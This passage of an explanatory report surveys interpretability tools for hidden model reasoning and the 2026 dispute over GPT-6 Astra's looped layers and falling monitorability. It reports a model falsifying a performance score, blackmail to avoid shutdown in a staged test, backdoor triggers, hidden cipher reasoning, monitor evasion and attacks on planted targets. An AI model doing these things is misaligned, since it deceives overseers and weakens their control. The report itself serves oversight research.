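These results suggest that text-trained models do some of their silent reasoning with concepts close to words. The words don't have to be in the language of the conversation. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big", and replacing it with "long" changed the Chinese answer to match.

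The lens can also reveal things an overseer would want to know. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score by editing the file that contained it, the lens showed "manipulation". In a staged scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing such concepts reduced how often the model wrote that it was being tested, from 71% of attempts to 3%, and blackmail rose from none to 13 in 180 attempts.

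However, much computation takes place outside the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. When researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo instead, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers caution that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

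There is less reason to expect word-like concepts in a system that never learned from human text. A language model may have to express almost any concept it uses, so it benefits from storing concepts in a form it can easily turn into words. AlphaZero only has to choose moves, and the Tiny Recursive Model only has to fill in grids. For these systems, the same calculation would produce a list of moves or colours, and we could learn little from it about the idea behind them. Schut and colleagues found useful directions inside AlphaZero, but the grandmasters had to learn from examples what those directions meant.

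### Turning a vector into sentences

A list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to describe hidden states in sentences. The first model, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and has to produce a vector ĥ as close as possible to the original. Training reduces

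average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by correcting its errors, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that let the reconstructor match the original vector more closely. Both start as copies of the model under study and train first on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each state. The reconstructed vectors accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the originals after this first stage and 60% to 80% after full training.

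Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. The two models could, in principle, learn to use "banana" to mean deception, which would allow perfect reconstruction but mislead human readers. Starting from readable summaries and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point make such a code less likely.

False details may also have little effect on the reconstruction. An explanation might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty, yet still produce nearly the right vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations often get the theme right and the details wrong. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

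The part of the vector that an explanation misses might also be the important part. The J-space makes up at most 10% of the variance, so an explanation could account for 80% of a state's variance and still leave out everything the lens would have found.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested some explanations by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and according to the explanation, the model was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the explanation to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

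Explanations can be useful even when they are partly wrong, if researchers treat them as leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model had assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated replies.

### Decoding continuous thoughts

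These studies used models that normally reason in text. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) instead examined two models built for latent reasoning. On logic puzzles, these models could nearly always reach the same answers without their latent steps. Where the steps did matter, the researchers could decode the expected solution in up to 65–93% of the cases the models got right.

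The researchers also tried to recover the reasoning without knowing the expected solution. They found a verifiable solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. Failure to find one could be a useful warning that an answer is wrong, but an overseer still wouldn't know what went wrong.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied Coconut and CODI in Llama and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Projecting the latent vectors onto the vocabulary gave a top token that matched the corresponding written step 38% of the time. The paper describes the vectors as faithful, compressed versions of the reasoning steps.

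Their causal tests support a weaker conclusion. Removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with the vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas swapping written reasoning in the same way changed 95%. Yet a single edit designed to push one vector towards a chosen answer changed 24.1%. A latent vector can evidently influence an answer strongly even if the model hardly relies on it in normal use. Aswal and colleagues found the same with Coconut on ProsQA.

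Chang and colleagues then used such edits to raise accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. One of their methods moves a vector towards the correct answer, which a user wouldn't normally know.

### A probe for hidden bad intentions

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) asked whether a probe could detect harmful reasoning in continuous thoughts when the output looks harmless. Ramjee used Coconut's method to train GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 10,000 short social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning.

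The training also used two trigger tokens. The first, the arming trigger, appeared with immoral reasoning but a moral action. The second, the release trigger, allowed the immoral action only if the first was also present. In 1,000 new situations, the model chose a moral action 94.2% of the time with no trigger, 91.7% with the arming trigger, 93.8% with the release trigger and 12.4% with both.

Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, two cases in which the model acts differently. The main test was whether the probes could also distinguish prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with no trigger, where the model's actions look nearly the same. Random guessing would be right half the time.

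| Probe accuracy at latent thought | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison used in training | 97.2% | 96.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| New comparison | 89.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 64.8% | 58.3% |

The paper's text reports transfer accuracy above 88% for every thought, but this holds only for the training comparison. In the new comparison, the probe was accurate on the first thought but not much better than guessing by the sixth. Ramjee suggests that the model plans something immoral in its early thoughts and suppresses the plan in later ones.

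A simpler explanation is that the probe detects the trigger. In both comparisons, the arming trigger is the only difference between the two prompts. The first thought comes directly after the prompt, so it may only carry a trace of the trigger, which may fade in later thoughts. The release trigger alone hardly changed the thoughts, so an extra token doesn't always have this effect. But the model had also learned to ignore the release trigger unless the arming trigger was present. Detecting a bad intention that arose by itself would be harder, because researchers would have neither a trigger nor thousands of labelled examples.

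### Reading a cipher

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested whether hidden states can help people read a code without its key. They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The model still wrote its final answers in English.

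The test questions asked for things like the capital of the state where a famous person was born. Fang and Marks applied the logit lens to each position in the encoded reasoning and dropped repeated words. A smaller model then turned the remaining words into a readable paragraph, and another model compared the paragraph with the true reasoning. The translations were best from around layer 58, where the model's states often corresponded to the English word it was about to encode. Leaving out low-confidence words improved the translations considerably.

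This code was easy to decode from the model's hidden states because the model had learned to reason in English, and a light form of training had then taught it to encode the same reasoning. Fang and Marks warn that a code that emerges from reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not correspond to English at all.

### A diffusion model with readable drafts

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of a model with latent steps. DiffusionGemma is a 26-billion-parameter text diffusion model from Google DeepMind. It generates text in blocks of 256 tokens. Each block starts as random tokens, and the model revises the whole block up to 48 times, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. After each revision, it carries forward the current tokens and a vector for each position that blends possible tokens, much as *Soft Thinking*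 does.

If these vectors count as unreadable, the model's opaque serial depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. It is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma figure, if they count as readable. Engels and colleagues therefore tested how much of each vector the model needs. When they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and replaced the rest with a uniform background, scores on mathematics, science and programming tests stayed the same.

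Across 800 real user prompts, over 85% of those tokens, even in the first revisions, were the token that finally appeared at that position or nearby, or one with a similar meaning. So the vectors mostly contain guesses about the final text. The remaining tokens could still carry information that people would miss.

DiffusionGemma also did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of monitorability, although its written reasoning was shorter. This may be partly because its answers spanned many blocks. Each finished block becomes ordinary text that the next one builds on, so long reasoning still has to pass through words.

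Within a block, the final text can leave out a necessary step. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" whenever a number ended in 3. In some attempts it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 is still easy to see in the earlier drafts.

### Could these tools replace written reasoning?

The best argument for reading hidden states is that they may be harder to fake than text. A model can write an explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. But when it works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, some internal state has to carry the information that leads to "eight", whatever the model writes. Tools that read these states might therefore detect information that a chain of thought leaves out.

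This advantage could disappear if developers used the tools to penalize models during training. OpenAI's experiment with reward hacking showed that a penalty for suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it, and a penalty based on a lens might do the same. Most of the hidden state lies outside the J-space, so a model would have plenty of room to store the information elsewhere.

Training can change what the lens shows. Anthropic trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens during uninterrupted tasks. The model also behaved better, and removing those concepts largely reversed the improvement, so in this case the new readings reflected a real change in the model.

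The main argument against relying on these tools is that they have worked in favourable conditions. DiffusionGemma passes on averages of token vectors, which keeps its states close to words. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes, could make future models much more opaque. A natural language autoencoder can write whole sentences, but it can describe a new concept only in existing words, as with the translator that Andreas and colleagues built for agents' codes.

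Detailed readings also take a lot of compute. If an explanation is 200 tokens long, the verbaliser, which is as large as the model it describes, needs about 200 forward passes to describe one hidden state. Explaining 1,000 continuous thoughts would take about 200,000 passes, far more than the model needed to produce them. A monitor, by contrast, can read thousands of tokens of written reasoning in a single parallel pass. Probes and vocabulary projection need much less compute, but they return only a score or a few words. Overseers could use them to choose which states to examine in detail, but might then miss states that these methods fail to flag.

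A translation is also hard to check when nobody knows what the original means. Fang and Marks could decode the cipher to see whether their method had worked, and researchers studying Coconut and CODI could compare latent steps with written solutions. If a system had found its own way to reason, researchers would have no known answer to compare with, so they could check a translation only by testing whether it predicts what the system does, as with an unreadable chain of thought.

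## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning became a public controversy in September 2026, when a news report claimed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, loops some of its layers, running them more than once per token. The claim comes from an unnamed source. OpenAI has made one public statement about the model's depth, and most measurements of Astra's reasoning come from OpenAI's own tests. None of this evidence directly shows how looping affected the model.

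### The report and the reply

The claim first appeared on 1 September in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Hashim, it came from someone with knowledge of Astra's development, who called the technique recurrent depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (Arike, 2026) adds that the article compared the technique to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

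Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Three colleagues, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Micah Carroll, made similar statements. Pachocki did not deny that Astra loops its layers. When Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

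His statement leaves a lot open, because OpenAI has not said how many layers GPT-4 has. The blog Astral Codex Ten supposes 120 for the sake of illustration. Astra could then run up to 240 layers per token, which might mean 60 stored layers run four times, 120 run twice or 240 run once. With the vector width and context length from the earlier example of opaque serial depth, 240 layers come to

240 × 86 = 20,640

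Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning that exceeded 17,000, so this would be a little higher, but still far below the millions that continuous thoughts could reach. Arike guesses that Astra uses three or four loops.

Some of the coverage overstated what looping does. The controlled comparisons don't support the claim by Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Dense looped models mainly save parameters, and *SMELT* estimated savings of at most 18% in training computation for mixtures of experts. Looping also doesn't remove the written chain of thought, and Astra still writes one.

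### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published its test results with the model on 3 September, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the standard tests, Astra performs a task and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as the monitor. The monitor answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced these tests, defines the score as

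score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of the relevant cases and correctly clears 80% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

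OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also writes an empty or nearly empty chain more often than Sol. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on three sets of tasks but remained on two others. On those two, a change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them on what looked like independent grounds, much as Claude had argued for fish without mentioning the hint.

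The drop still matters even though comparing chains of equal length helps to explain it, because overseers have to work with the chains a model actually writes. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on almost every set of tasks. Its higher scores for actions alone are only partly encouraging. In two sets of tasks, Astra's final answers gave more information about what had influenced them, but OpenAI attributed several of the other gains to flaws in the tests or mistakes by the monitor.

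Another test measured how well a model can control the form of its reasoning. OpenAI gave models questions from existing benchmarks, along with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to alternate capital and small letters. This is harder in a long chain, so the fairest comparison is between chains of similar length. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, these are the shares that followed the instruction:

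| Model | Instruction followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model that can control its written reasoning could also tailor it to an overseer, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing. As recently as March, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to avoid detection. It sometimes succeeded, and did so more often than Sol, but a monitor designed for the test that could read both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text. This fits the depth argument, since a task that needs written steps still leaves a record of them. But fewer tasks now need such steps. Results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task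 Astra can handle without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. That is true of the results on evasion, but Astra's score also fell in the standard tests, where nobody told it to hide anything.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model to be better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so a model that writes less might get fewer flags for that reason alone. Tests that check actions avoid this problem. In one such test, Sol mounted a substantial attack on a planted target outside its task in 55.4% of attempts at maximum effort, and Astra never did. In the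 programming simulation, Astra also showed awareness that it might be in a test more often than Sol did (9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8%), which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the increase in controllability, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning and went together with the ability to work without written steps. OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only controllability. Looping would be more likely to affect the ability to work without written steps, and the system card doesn't rule that out.

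### Arithmetic without written steps

An independent tester tried to measure this ability more directly. In results posted online in September, a program generated chains of simple calculations, such as

a = 8, b = 9, c = 2, d = 3

b = b − d

d = a + 1

b = b − c

Here b becomes 6, d becomes 9, and b then becomes 4. The chains in the test were longer, and the model had to reply with only the final value of one variable. The tester discarded any response that used reasoning tokens. The chain length at which Astra's success rate fell to half was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times that of GPT-4.

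The tester then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long, simple chain without carrying out every step. Multiplication and division make some results much more common than others, which helps a model guess. New versions of the test used only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a similar operation on binary digits. Every model did worse on these, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

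That is a large gap, though the test can't show what caused it. Better training could teach a model to use the same layers more effectively. Each line of the prompt also ended with an unfinished comment, which gave the models extra positions to compute at, like filler dots, and some models may use such positions better than others. The result agrees with a separate test quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without written steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of the tasks, for example, Astra would have solved about 68%.

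The tester also suggested that the number of loops per token might understate how deep the hidden computation can go. In Huginn, later passes can overwrite the cache entries of earlier ones to save memory. If a model makes ten passes per token but has room for only five, pass 6 overwrites the entry from pass 1. On its own pass 1, the next token then reads what the previous token computed on pass 6. A late result can therefore re-enter near the bottom of the network without first becoming a word, and the hidden path grows by about five passes with every token. After 1,000 tokens it could be 5,000 passes long, although no token received more than ten.

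Pachocki didn't specify whether his figure refers to a whole answer or a single token, and it would cover this case only if it refers to a whole answer. There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache this way. The idea also fits the arithmetic results poorly. Software normally reads a prompt in parallel, so every position finishes pass 1 before any position reaches pass 6. The shortcut is available only when the model generates text one token at a time, and in this test it generated only the answer.

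### What a factor of two allows

People who found Pachocki's figure reassuring generally think total depth matters, not looping itself. Arike cites a commentator known as thebes, who argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, calls looping "a tiny architectural tweak" and says a larger ordinary model would also need to write less. Astral Codex Ten adds that if a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing, a 1,000-layer model could hide it as well as a 100-layer model looped ten times.

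This is a good argument about any one model at a fixed depth. Arike accepts it and even guesses that the looped model would be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same layers limits what the model can compute.

Greenblatt mainly worries that the depth might not stay fixed. He points out that Pachocki's statement is consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now but could easily turn up. Adding layers to an ordinary model makes all of training slower and more expensive, while deepening a looped model might take only a new setting or a little extra training. Huginn, for example, averaged 32 loops in training but ran with 64 at test time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

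Competition will push companies to add more loops only if the extra loops improve the model enough to justify the added computation. The evidence so far suggests that the improvements soon become too small. Loopie and the largest *SMELT* model use two passes. Raschka describes another example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model trained on 28 trillion tokens that runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that more passes barely improved the model and made training much slower. Astral Codex Ten also notes that computation used for loops can't be used to write more tokens. But these looped models are probably far smaller than Astra, and the best number of loops could be different at its size. Since April, outsiders have also speculated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos uses looped layers, but this hasn't been confirmed.

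Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a modest limit on depth achieves much. Specialists in circuit complexity have so far told him that such a limit is useful only if it is very low, and he calls a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". The definition of text-based reasoning in Roger's prediction market is far more permissive, with a limit of 100,000 serial operations. Roger estimates that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so the model could loop 250 times before reaching that limit.

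Arike's figures lend Irving some support. In a study Arike worked on, models needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task they could complete without written reasoning. If that held generally, twice as many layers would multiply the length by

2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2

Arike warns that several other differences between the models could have affected the estimate, and he expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Still, a model could stay within Pachocki's factor of two and do far more reasoning without writing it out. Astra's test results look consistent with that, whether the cause is looping, better training or both.

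### Explanations and later models

Pachocki gave his fuller explanation on 6 September in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which lists three reasons why monitoring is getting weaker. Looping isn't among them. First, models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, improved pretraining makes them much more capable without written steps.

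OpenAI followed this in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote. It found that models reason better without written steps when they predict text more accurately after pretraining. Some architectural changes also improve this kind of reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. So Pachocki was right that monitoring would weaken even without new architectures, but architecture evidently contributes too.

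OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

The system card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. In the same card, the UK AI Security Institute describes using GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), this monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning.

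This result is the opposite of the one in OpenAI's 2025 experiment on reward hacking, where reading the reasoning helped the monitor. Here, a plausible explanation in the text may have led the monitor to judge an action harmless. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases or explain the result, and the institute points out that two models from the same family may miss the same problems. OpenAI had temporarily required the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, which the institute says made its tests less effective and harder to compare.

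Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak said he believed the reason was his months of warnings about the loss of monitorability. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account. Korbak and Balesni had publicly backed Pachocki's statement about depth a month before the dismissals, so their concern about monitorability doesn't mean they thought the figure was false.

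### Disclosure and legal limits

Proposals to report monitorability predate Astra. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the 2025 paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has them file this information with the EU's AI Office.

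Greenblatt wants more specific information about architecture. He asked whether OpenAI could run Astra much deeper with little or no further training, whether its unwritten reasoning had improved faster than the trend, and whether the design would make it natural to add far more depth in future models. OpenAI partly answered the second question in the system card but has not publicly answered the other two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, opaque serial depth, would give developers a common way to report depth, but a single figure for the released model wouldn't show how far they could increase that depth.

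Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, which he says will take "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. The three dismissed researchers go further, arguing in an open letter that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it any more. OpenAI has said it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations, but it doesn't specify the limit in the system card.

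Pachocki wants governments or other bodies to require AI developers to meet safety standards before they continue. Outside auditors, government agencies or international organisations could enforce these standards. He doesn't propose a maximum depth, and such a limit would be hard to design. A law against looping would not cover very deep models without loops, while a limit on layers per token would not cover improvements from better pretraining. A rule based on monitorability tests would cover both, but developers could train their models to do well on those particular tests.

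On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people there for four months. One claim they will test is that overseers could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. The arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.
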